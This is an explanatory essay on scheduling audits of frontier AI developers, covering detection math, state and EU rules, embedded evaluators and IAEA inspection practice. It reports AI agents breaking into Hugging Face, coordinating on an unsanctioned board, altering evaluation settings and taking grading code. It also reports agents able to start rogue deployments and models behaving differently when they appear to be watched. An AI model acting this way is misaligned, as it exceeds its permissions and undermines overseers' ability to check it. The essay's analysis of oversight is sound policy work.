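# How often frontier AI developers should be audited when capability gains are hard to predict

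## What an audit schedule has to decide

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In an audit, people who are independent of the development team and have access to non-public information check whether a developer's safety claims and conduct meet a stated standard. An audit schedule specifies how often audits happen, whether the developer knows the dates in advance, how thorough the audits are, what can trigger one outside the regular dates, and what happens if the auditors find a breach.

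AI audits are hard to schedule because model abilities can rise unpredictably between them. A yearly audit may describe systems that the company replaced months ago. Permanent auditors are expensive and take up the time of the engineers who keep the systems safe.

### What auditors examine

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Models and systems include what the models can do, the filters that block dangerous requests, and the security around the model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Hardware matters because an unannounced training run, or a model used only by the company's staff, still takes up computing power that can be accounted for. Governance covers who decides on a release, how the company responds to incidents, and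 whether staff follow the written policy.

This breadth is meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which is mistaking a correct finding about one component for a finding about the whole company. Auditors might establish that a flagship chatbot is well controlled but not examine an internal research model running with wider permissions. They might also find the public interface secure but never look at the servers that hold the weights.

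A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations conducted on frontier models, and much outside testing has fit that description. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the final model, along with a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning text, and ran a set of software tasks. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. Testing like this can show a lot about what one model can do, but it cannot establish whether the company monitors the copies its own employees are running.

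METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to an audit. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies, examining whether AI agents at work inside them could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. This required non-public information about how each company used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, and it expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. It designed the exercise to recur periodically instead of following product releases, which makes sense when the conclusions could be out of date so soon. The exercise had a serious weakness as an audit, because any company could drop out silently before approving the use of its information.

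Audits and evaluations also differ in timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Auditors still use evaluations as evidence, and they can also examine the evaluations themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which outsiders review how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

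### Deliberate violations and unnoticed crossings

The word "breach" covers two different events. It can mean a deliberate violation of a rule, such as concealing a training run, skipping a required test, or operating a copy of a model with its safeguards removed. A model can also cross a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards, without anyone noticing.

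When a violation is deliberate, someone at the company knows about it and can plan around the auditors. If audits take place every December, the violator can stop in November and resume in January. An audit schedule works against such a person mainly by deterring them, because it makes the violation seem not worth the risk before any audit begins. Where deterrence succeeds, the auditors find no violation because none occurred.

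When a model crosses a capability threshold unnoticed, the developer has not decided to cross it. The developer cannot time the crossing around an audit, because it does not know the crossing has happened, and the threat of a fine will not delay it. An audit schedule can, however, provide information early enough for somebody to act on it.

Information about Anthropic's July 2026 models was hard to get even with unusual access. The company had set an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In the public version of its August risk report, it acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section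 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date its judgement applied to.

More data did not resolve the doubt. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain how to read it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. If that continues, disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed will probably become more common.

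An unknowing breach can become a deliberate one if the developer suspects a crossing and avoids measuring it, or learns of it and keeps quiet. Heavy penalties for crossings could encourage this by giving the developer a reason not to look. A schedule that suits one kind of breach may therefore do little about the other, or may make it harder to address.

### The choices in a schedule

The audit interval, τ, is the time between one audit and the next. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes annual audits as the professional baseline for high-risk areas, but warns that findings about frontier AI can lose relevance much faster than auditors can revisit them. It also identifies a limit on how frequent audits can be, because repeated reviews disrupt the same busy teams however many auditors are available.

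A developer can know how often audits happen without knowing when the next one will come. The audit probability, a, is the chance that an audit takes place in a given period. Suppose auditors come once a year. If they draw the month by lot, a is 1/12 for every month, as seen from the start of the year. If they always come in December, a is 0 for eleven months and 1 for the twelfth. Both schedules may take the same amount of auditors' time, but a developer that needs only the spring to commit a violation risks an audit under the lottery and not under the fixed date. Unannounced audits, whose dates the developer does not know in advance, create that risk. Keeping the date secret does not in itself help auditors detect a capability threshold crossing that even the developer has not noticed.

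Thoroughness affects the per-audit detection probability, d, which is the chance that an audit finds an existing breach. This chance depends heavily on the kind of breach. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks on one system, at a cost they loosely estimate at $300,000 to $600,000. These audits can catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but they rely largely on the company's own statements and cannot detect intentional concealment. The next level takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. It can expose sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results, but not an undisclosed training run. Only the top two levels, at several million dollars a year, aim to address deliberate deception, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered neither achievable yet.

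So a single figure for d can be misleading. A three-week audit might have a reasonable chance of finding an ability that ordinary tests bring out, but almost no chance of finding a hidden training run. Repeating the audit every month would barely increase the chance of finding the hidden run.

Audits can be triggered by the calendar or by something the developer does or measures, such as a new training run or a serious incident. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the trigger to the speed of change: annual or semi-annual reviews for governance and safety culture, event-based reviews for training runs and releases, and continuous automated monitoring for settings that change daily. They would also attach conditions to each audit conclusion, so that it lapses when the facts it rests on change. They acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should count.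 Event triggers can also miss unforeseen gains, because they respond only to events that somebody has thought to list and can observe.

Lastly, the schedule needs consequences. The penalty for a deliberate violation has to be large enough to deter a developer given the chance of discovery in each period, a × d, which is 16% if a is 0.5 and d is 0.32. An innocent crossing should lead to a remedy, such as stronger safeguards or a halt to internal use until they are in place.

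### What repeated audits add up to

An audit that misses most breaches can still be worth having if it happens often enough. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a small example about audits of data protection. A company has 20 controls, one of which is deficient. The auditors inspect 8 of the 20, and when they inspect a deficient control they recognise the fault with probability 0.8. The chance of finding it in one audit is

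d = (8/20) × 0.8 = 0.32.

The chance of missing it is then 0.68. If the breach lasts and each audit misses it independently of the others, the chance that n audits in a row all miss it is (1 − d)^n, and the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − d)^n.

If each audit has a detection rate, d, of 0.32, the chance of detection over three audits is 1 − 0.68³, or about 0.69. Reaching 95% would take eight audits. The auditors could also reach 95% in three audits by inspecting 16 controls each time, which doubles d to 0.64. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that the length of the audit cycle matters less than the detection rate within it.

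That conclusion holds for a breach that does its damage slowly. The formula counts audits, but the harm depends on how long the breach goes undetected. If it takes three audits to find a breach that began just after the last visit, discovery takes three years with yearly audits and nine months with quarterly ones. Detection time is the time between the start of a breach and its discovery, and critical time is the longest detection time that still leaves someone able to prevent the harm. Suppose the critical time is four months, audits are yearly, and the breach is equally likely to begin on any date. The chance of an audit within those four months is one in three. More thorough audits cannot make up for an interval much longer than the critical time. Here, even perfect auditors would be too late two times out of three, and auditors with d = 0.32 would be in time only about 11% of the time.

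The example optimistically assumes that audits are independent. If the auditors inspected the same 8 controls every year, three audits would find the fault with probability 0.40 instead of 0.69, and more audits would not raise the probability above 0.40. The example also assumes that the breach persists, but a deliberate violator can arrange for it not to.

More frequent audits are more expensive and produce more false alarms, which are findings of a breach where there is none. If each audit of a compliant developer has a 5% chance of a false alarm, yearly audits produce one about every twenty years. Monthly audits have a 46% chance of producing at least one in a single year, assuming the audits are independent. When a false alarm would suspend a release or lead to a public accusation, this limits how often a given test is worth repeating.

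### Where the evidence comes from

Little of the evidence on audit frequency comes from audits of AI developers. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in their full sense of the term did not exist, and several of the assessments since then have been pilots. Present practice, including laws that require a yearly audit, can show which intervals and what access companies and legislators have accepted, but not yet whether audits at those intervals catch breaches in time.

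The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, bases its inspection frequency on how long a violator would need to turn that material into a weapon. How far this method carries over to AI depends on whether anyone can estimate a comparable time. Inspection games model an inspector with limited resources and a party that may gain from breaking a rule. They show how penalties and audit probability interact once someone has specified what each side stands to win or lose. Reliability models, developed for equipment whose faults stay hidden until somebody checks, can be applied to a model that crosses a capability threshold unnoticed, but they require an estimate of how often such crossings occur. The record of AI progress can inform that estimate, though past jumps may be a poor guide to the next one.

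In experiments, people behave only partly as the games predict. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarises laboratory findings in which higher punishment leads to less inspection, but offenders respond to penalties more strongly than the theoretical equilibrium implies. Simulations can vary the timing and accuracy of audits far more freely than any regulator could, but their results depend on the behaviour their designers build in. Field studies of inspection in other industries involve real firms and real penalties. They are most relevant to deterrence, and much less to finding an ability that the developer itself has not noticed.

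## How often frontier developers are audited now

As of December 2026, no American state requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits. Illinois will be the first, when it starts requiring yearly audits in January 2028. Until then, developers report to state agencies on fixed dates, publish risk summaries when they release a model, and run their own tests when a model has grown by a set amount. Outside evaluators also work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

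### Fixed dates

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an independent auditor if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, calls the law a significant step beyond those of California and New York because of this requirement.

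The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main section, which primarily requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The auditor also assesses internal controls and may read unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. But the developer sets the framework's capability thresholds, and the auditor doesn't have to test any models, so a developer that set a threshold too high could probably still pass the audit.

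Legislators required an audit "annually" but didn't fix a month, so a developer that hired auditors in January 2028 and again in December 2029, 23 months later, would arguably comply. The company must publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it, but the auditors have no deadline for writing it. No clause provides for unannounced audits, which would be difficult anyway because the company hires the auditors.

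A yearly check on governance is within the range that Brundage and colleagues propose, but the Act doesn't require another audit when a company trains or releases a model. It is hard to predict how thorough the Illinois audits will be. The Act refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. A few weeks of reading documents might satisfy the law but would be unlikely to uncover a hidden training run.

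California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, requires no audit. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Illinois has adopted both the annual review and the quarterly summaries. The California law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The quarterly summaries cover the models that outsiders find hardest to see, but each developer writes its own summaries and may propose a different "reasonable schedule".

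*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, supports leaving companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Two laws that the state enacted on 9 September 2026 make a start:

- SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations must report to the state every year, but on their own methods, governance and funding. The law explicitly obliges no developer to hire one.
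- AB 1405, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises it, gives the agency until January 2029 to open a public register of AI auditors. From then on, nobody outside the register may sell or conduct the audits that the law covers.

MLex (2026) expects these laws to be a first step towards audit requirements. In New York, however, legislators left third-party audits out of the final Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after including them in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

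The nearest deadline for hiring an external auditor is the end of December 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to this White House deadline on 3 December, after signing an accord with the administration in September. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. A company could apparently meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The published commitments also set no interval for repeating the audit, and a company that misses the December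 deadline faces no penalty.

LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to retain licensed verification organisations, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. If it passed, Illinois could accept the federal audits in place of its own, provided they were substantially equivalent or stricter.

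The European Union has shorter intervals, but mostly for reviews that companies carry out themselves. Developers can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks reassess their safety frameworks at least every twelve months. With some exceptions, they also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

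### Releases, thresholds and incidents

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. "Deploy" means making the model available to third parties, so a model that only the company's own staff use doesn't require a summary, however capable it is. A substantially modified version of an old model does need one, but the developer defines "substantial" in its own framework. Illinois uses nearly the same wording.

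The European code goes further at release, since signatories are expected to have qualified outside evaluators test the model. They can skip this step if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

Companies have also tied testing to growth in the model itself, usually measured by effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the gains from better algorithms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed for them at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 set the threshold at a fourfold increase or six months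 of accumulated improvements.

These thresholds imply different schedules. If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, it would double every 3.6 months, quadruple every 7.2 months and grow sixfold every 9.3 months. Unlike a fixed schedule, a trigger of this kind makes testing more frequent when development speeds up. It fails if a model gains a dangerous ability without much growth in effective compute. The company also chooses the threshold and can change it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but does not require anyone's approval.

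Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California. In Illinois the period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and in California it starts when the developer discovers the incident, so neither deadline limits how long an incident can go unnoticed.

### Evaluators inside the company

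An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such a role in September 2026 as a way to verify that companies were slowing the development of more capable models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six METR staff. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

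OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay, so the public may get a finding late even if the company gets it in time. Embedded assessments can also be temporary. Transluce's pilot project at OpenAI was to last six weeks.

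With continuous access, assessors don't have to wait for the next audit date. But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, expects assessors who work in a company's office and socialise with its staff to become reluctant to criticise people they have befriended. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrusted the company's power to redact. Amodei replied that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

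METR's conduct so far gives some support to each side. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR publicly disagreed with the company's own risk report, which a captured evaluator would not do. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers outside the company therefore had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

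Evaluators who spend more time inside a company may not get more accurate test results. Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An assessor working from a staff account might therefore see better behaviour than the public does. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that such sampling does not let evaluators anticipate new problems.

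Staffing limits all of these schedules. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team, because it cannot audit work that none of its members understands. A team of six at one company is small by that standard. Requiring more frequent audits without training more auditors could make each audit shallower.

### Maximum penalties

| Law or agreement | Outside audit of developers | Maximum penalty |
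|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| California SB 53 | None required | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | None |
| California AB 1405 | None required; auditors must register from January 2029 | For auditors: removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
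| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Outside evaluation at release, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, no interval | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed auditors | None in force, since it is still a bill |

The maximum fine in Illinois applies to skipping the audit as well as to breaking the company's own safety framework. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a months-long audit costs perhaps $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped the audit once might pay no more in fines than it would have paid the auditors. The maximum triples for later violations. Whether fines of this size deter developers depends on how much they gain from a violation and how likely they are to be caught.

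American legislators have considered much larger fines. New York's RAISE Act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones until the amendment described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined annual third-party audits with fines tied to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. The bill capped fines at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the first fine could have reached $50 million.

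European fines rise with a company's turnover. For a developer with the equivalent of $20 billion in yearly turnover, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois. But the code is voluntary and the fines are for breaches of the AI Act, so a company that misses a six-month update does not automatically owe a fine.

### Who should choose the auditor

In Illinois the developer selects and pays its auditor, and the companies that signed the White House accord will also hire their own. LawAI objects that this gives auditors a financial reason to be lenient. An auditor that finds too many faults may lose the client to a competitor. Yearly audits do not remove the problem, because the developer still decides whether to hire the same auditor the next year.

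Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, Dean Ball, a policy writer, and other defenders of private auditing argue that specialist firms understand the technology better than a government agency can, and that competition will keep their methods current. Competition does this only if developers want demanding audits, and a developer that mainly wants to pass has reason to look for the least demanding firm. Hadfield's proposal therefore has governments license the auditors and hold them to account.

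Legislators have tried to limit the conflict of interest while still letting developers choose their auditors. The Illinois General Assembly barred the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and banned payment that depends on the audit's result. California's criteria for recognising auditors include a similar ban. AB 1405 also bars registered auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have made them wait twelve months after the audit, but the legislature dropped this requirement, according to CalMatters. None of these rules addresses the conflict that arises when an auditor hopes the developer will hire it again for another audit.

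Concern for their reputation may give AI auditors a reason to be rigorous. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares them to the large accounting firms and recalls that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, the energy company. The collapse gave other accountants good reason to be careful, but Arthur Andersen's reputation had not stopped it from approving the accounts. An auditor's reputation also suffers only if somebody discovers the error, which may take longer in AI than in accounting, where a company's bankruptcy is easy to notice.

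LawAI would prefer to make developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money. The insurer would therefore have a reason to inspect whenever the risk might have changed, not only once a year. But its losses are capped at the policy limit, which weakens that incentive for the catastrophes these laws define. Field trials in other industries provide evidence on whether changing who selects and pays an auditor helps.

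### Two cases and their dates

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated from outside and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI says that on 19 July, five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. METR published its account in August, at most about six weeks later.

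Six weeks is short compared with the year between annual audits, but METR was investigating an incident that was already known. The detection time is a separate figure, counted from the agents' first unsanctioned act, and the publication date gives only a loose upper limit on how far past 19 July it extended. If the episode had lasted a week, a yearly audit on a random date would have had about a 2% chance of falling during it. Auditors who came later might have found traces in the logs, but too late to stop the attack.

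The second case moved more slowly. METR's November review found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The review came two to three months after the report and almost four months after the date its findings applied to. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. If the critical time for crossing such a threshold were four months, an outside finding on this timetable would have left only days to respond.

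Nobody can calculate from these two cases how often breaches occur or how long they usually stay hidden. One was an attack by AI agents and the other a disputed measurement. Both are known because somebody found and published them, so they provide no information about undiscovered breaches. Two discoveries suggest about six breaches in total if outsiders find 32% of them, or about 40 if outsiders find 5%.

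Even a complete count of breaches would leave their average rate uncertain. If breaches occur independently at a constant average rate and exactly two happened in a year, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 a year, or from about one breach every four years to one every seven weeks.

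## How the IAEA sets inspection frequency

The IAEA aims to inspect often enough to notice missing nuclear material within roughly the time a country would need to turn it into weapon parts. It sets this frequency without estimating how often countries cheat.

Most of the IAEA's inspection work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons agree to let the IAEA verify that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The model agreement for these countries, published in 1972, aims for timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and for deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, either for a weapon or for an unknown purpose. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, point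 out that including unknown purposes matters a great deal, because the IAEA then does not have to prove that missing material went into a bomb.

The agreement did not define "timely" or "significant". Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that an IAEA advisory group worked on the problem for several years and in 1977 submitted numbers for the amount of material, the time allowed for detection, and the probabilities of detection and of a false alarm.

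### Amounts and deadlines

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2002) put it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). For low-enriched uranium, which a country would have to enrich further, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture.

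Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the IAEA's threshold amounts for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. His organisation estimated that a technically advanced country could make a 20-kiloton weapon from 3 kg of plutonium and a 1-kiloton weapon from 1 kg. If that is right, a country could take enough material for a weapon while inspectors were looking for a much larger loss.

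Conversion time is how long it would take to turn a material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA used estimates of conversion time to set its timeliness goals, which are targets for the longest time between a diversion and its discovery.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks | One month |
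| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that the violating country has already built every facility it needs, practised with substitute materials, and finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They also exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Most countries would therefore take longer to produce a usable weapon.

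Evenly spaced inspections would happen about twelve times a year for a one-month goal, four times for a three-month goal, and once for a one-year goal. The agreements limit how much the IAEA can inspect. A facility with very little material gets at most one routine inspection a year. For larger facilities that hold plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, the maximum is 30 × √L or 450 inspector-days a year, whichever is higher. L is the amount of material at the facility in "effective kilograms", which count a kilogram of plutonium as one and a kilogram of low-enriched uranium as far less. A plant with L = 900 can receive up to 900 inspector-days a year, and a plant with four times as much material can receive only twice as many.

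In the current edition of its glossary, the IAEA (2022) kept the significant quantities and conversion times unchanged but redefined "detection time" as the time available for detecting a step towards a weapon, for example from the diversion until the weapon's parts are ready. For AI audits, the term instead means how long discovery actually takes.

### How much to check on each visit

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything in a store, so the IAEA sets a target for the probability of detecting a diversion of a given size. In 2001 the targets for checking material accounts were 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"). By 2022 the IAEA also listed 50% as a common middle level. These are planning targets, not measured success rates.

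Suppose a store holds 100 identical containers with 1.6 kg of plutonium in each. To obtain 8 kg, a country would have to empty at least five of them and falsify the records. If inspectors pick n of the N containers at random, any one falsified container escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all r falsified containers escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and solving for n gives the IAEA's sampling formula:

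n = N(1 − β^(1/r)).

With N = 100, r = 5 and β = 0.1, n is 100 × (1 − 0.1^0.2), or 36.9, so the inspectors check 37 containers. A target detection probability of 50% would require checking 13 containers, and a target of 20% would require checking 5.

If the country instead removed 0.4 kg from each of 20 containers, r would rise to 20 and the required sample would fall to 11. But the inspectors would then have to notice that a container was a quarter short, which is harder than noticing that it was empty. The IAEA therefore divides its samples between methods that find large losses and more precise methods that find small ones.

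The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a falsified container when they check it. If they recognised it only 80% of the time, checking 37 containers would give a detection probability of about 83% instead of 90%. The IAEA acknowledges that the actual detection probability can fall below the target for this reason.

The IAEA also limits the probability of a false alarm. In 2001 it usually allowed at most 5%, and in 2022 it gave 1% as an example. *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts, 2012) warns that even a low rate becomes a political problem as inspections multiply. The IAEA carried out 1,750 inspections in 2010. If each had included one test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and no country had diverted anything, there would have been about 88 false alarms. A 1% rate would have cut this to about 18, but inspectors would have needed to see a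 larger discrepancy before raising the alarm, which makes a real loss easier to hide.

### Gradual and sudden diversion

In a protracted diversion, a country removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period, which is the time between two full inventories. Inspectors look for this by checking the plant's accounts:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory.

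A store of intact fuel assemblies should show no discrepancy. Plants that process powders and liquids usually show some, because no measurement is exact. Cochran gives the example of a pilot plant that separates plutonium from 80 tonnes of used fuel a year. The fuel contains about 1% plutonium, or 800 kg, and a typical discrepancy of 0.5% to 1% is 4 to 8 kg. A country could therefore hide up to one significant quantity a year within the measurement error, or up to ten significant quantities in a commercial plant ten times the size.

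More frequent inspections would not solve this problem, because repeating a measurement averages out random errors but not systematic ones, such as those from a scale that always reads slightly high. Carlson and colleagues report that, for the largest of these plants, experts expected that accounting could not detect the loss of one significant quantity of plutonium over a year.

In an abrupt diversion, a country takes a significant quantity all at once. The loss might be obvious at the next full inventory, but by then the country could have finished the weapon parts. Inspectors therefore also verify the inventory at interim inspections. The timeliness goals apply to abrupt diversion, so they can require monthly visits to a plant that takes a full inventory much less often.

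### Random dates

Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, described how an operator could exploit regular inspections at plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges. Inspectors visited monthly and usually stayed for several days. After they left, the operator could feed undeclared uranium into the centrifuges and keep the extra enriched uranium.

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. However, its safeguards agreements let it make some routine inspections without notice. For plants that make low-enriched uranium fuel, it developed short-notice random inspections, held on random dates with less warning than usual.

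These inspections rely on mailbox declarations. The operator submits its operating data to a "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors later compare the entries with the material they find. The operator must make each entry before it knows whether anyone will check it, so it cannot adjust the records after learning of an inspection.

The mailbox lets the IAEA cover every shipment without sending inspectors to each one. Suppose a plant ships fuel every week, and inspectors check the shipments in six random weeks of the year. They have a 74% chance of catching at least one false declaration if a diversion requires ten, but only a 12% chance if it requires one. Random inspections therefore save the most effort when a violator has to repeat the violation.

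Roberts accepts that fewer, more random inspections may be justified by their lower cost, but warns that they leave time to divert material if none falls within the period set by the timeliness goal. In the example above, the chance that no inspector comes during a given four-week period is about 60%. This would be a serious gap for plutonium, which has a one-month goal, but a much smaller one for low-enriched uranium, which has a one-year goal. For plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the agreements allow enough inspection for inspectors to be present continuously. Game theorists have modelled the IAEA's choice between fixed and random dates.

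### Whether a month is soon enough

Cochran accepted the estimate that a country could turn metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days. He calculated that in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. The one-month timeliness goal puzzled him because it is about three times as long as the conversion time. A country that diverted metal just after a monthly inspection could have the parts ready almost three weeks before the next one.

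He also argued that even detection within days would leave no time for diplomacy, because IAEA staff would have to report to the agency's Board of Governors, and the Board to the United Nations Security Council, before international pressure could begin. The critical time is therefore the conversion time minus the time needed to respond. If conversion takes 10 days and the response takes 30, no inspection interval is short enough. Cochran concluded that countries without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or to run plants that could produce it.

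Defenders of the IAEA can reply that the advisory group never presented its numbers as guarantees. As Cochran himself noted, the group called them provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not requirements. The conversion times also assume a level of preparation that many countries have not reached. In addition, the IAEA aims to deter diversion as well as detect it. The risk of discovery may deter a country even if discovery would come too late to stop it from making a weapon.

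The deterrence argument is stronger for random inspections than for fixed ones. Deterrence also depends on what happens after detection. Roberts argues that a country has little reason to hold back if it thinks it can ignore, delay or withstand the consequences. After inspectors found evidence of undeclared plutonium production in North Korea, the IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance. North Korea later declared that it had nuclear weapons.

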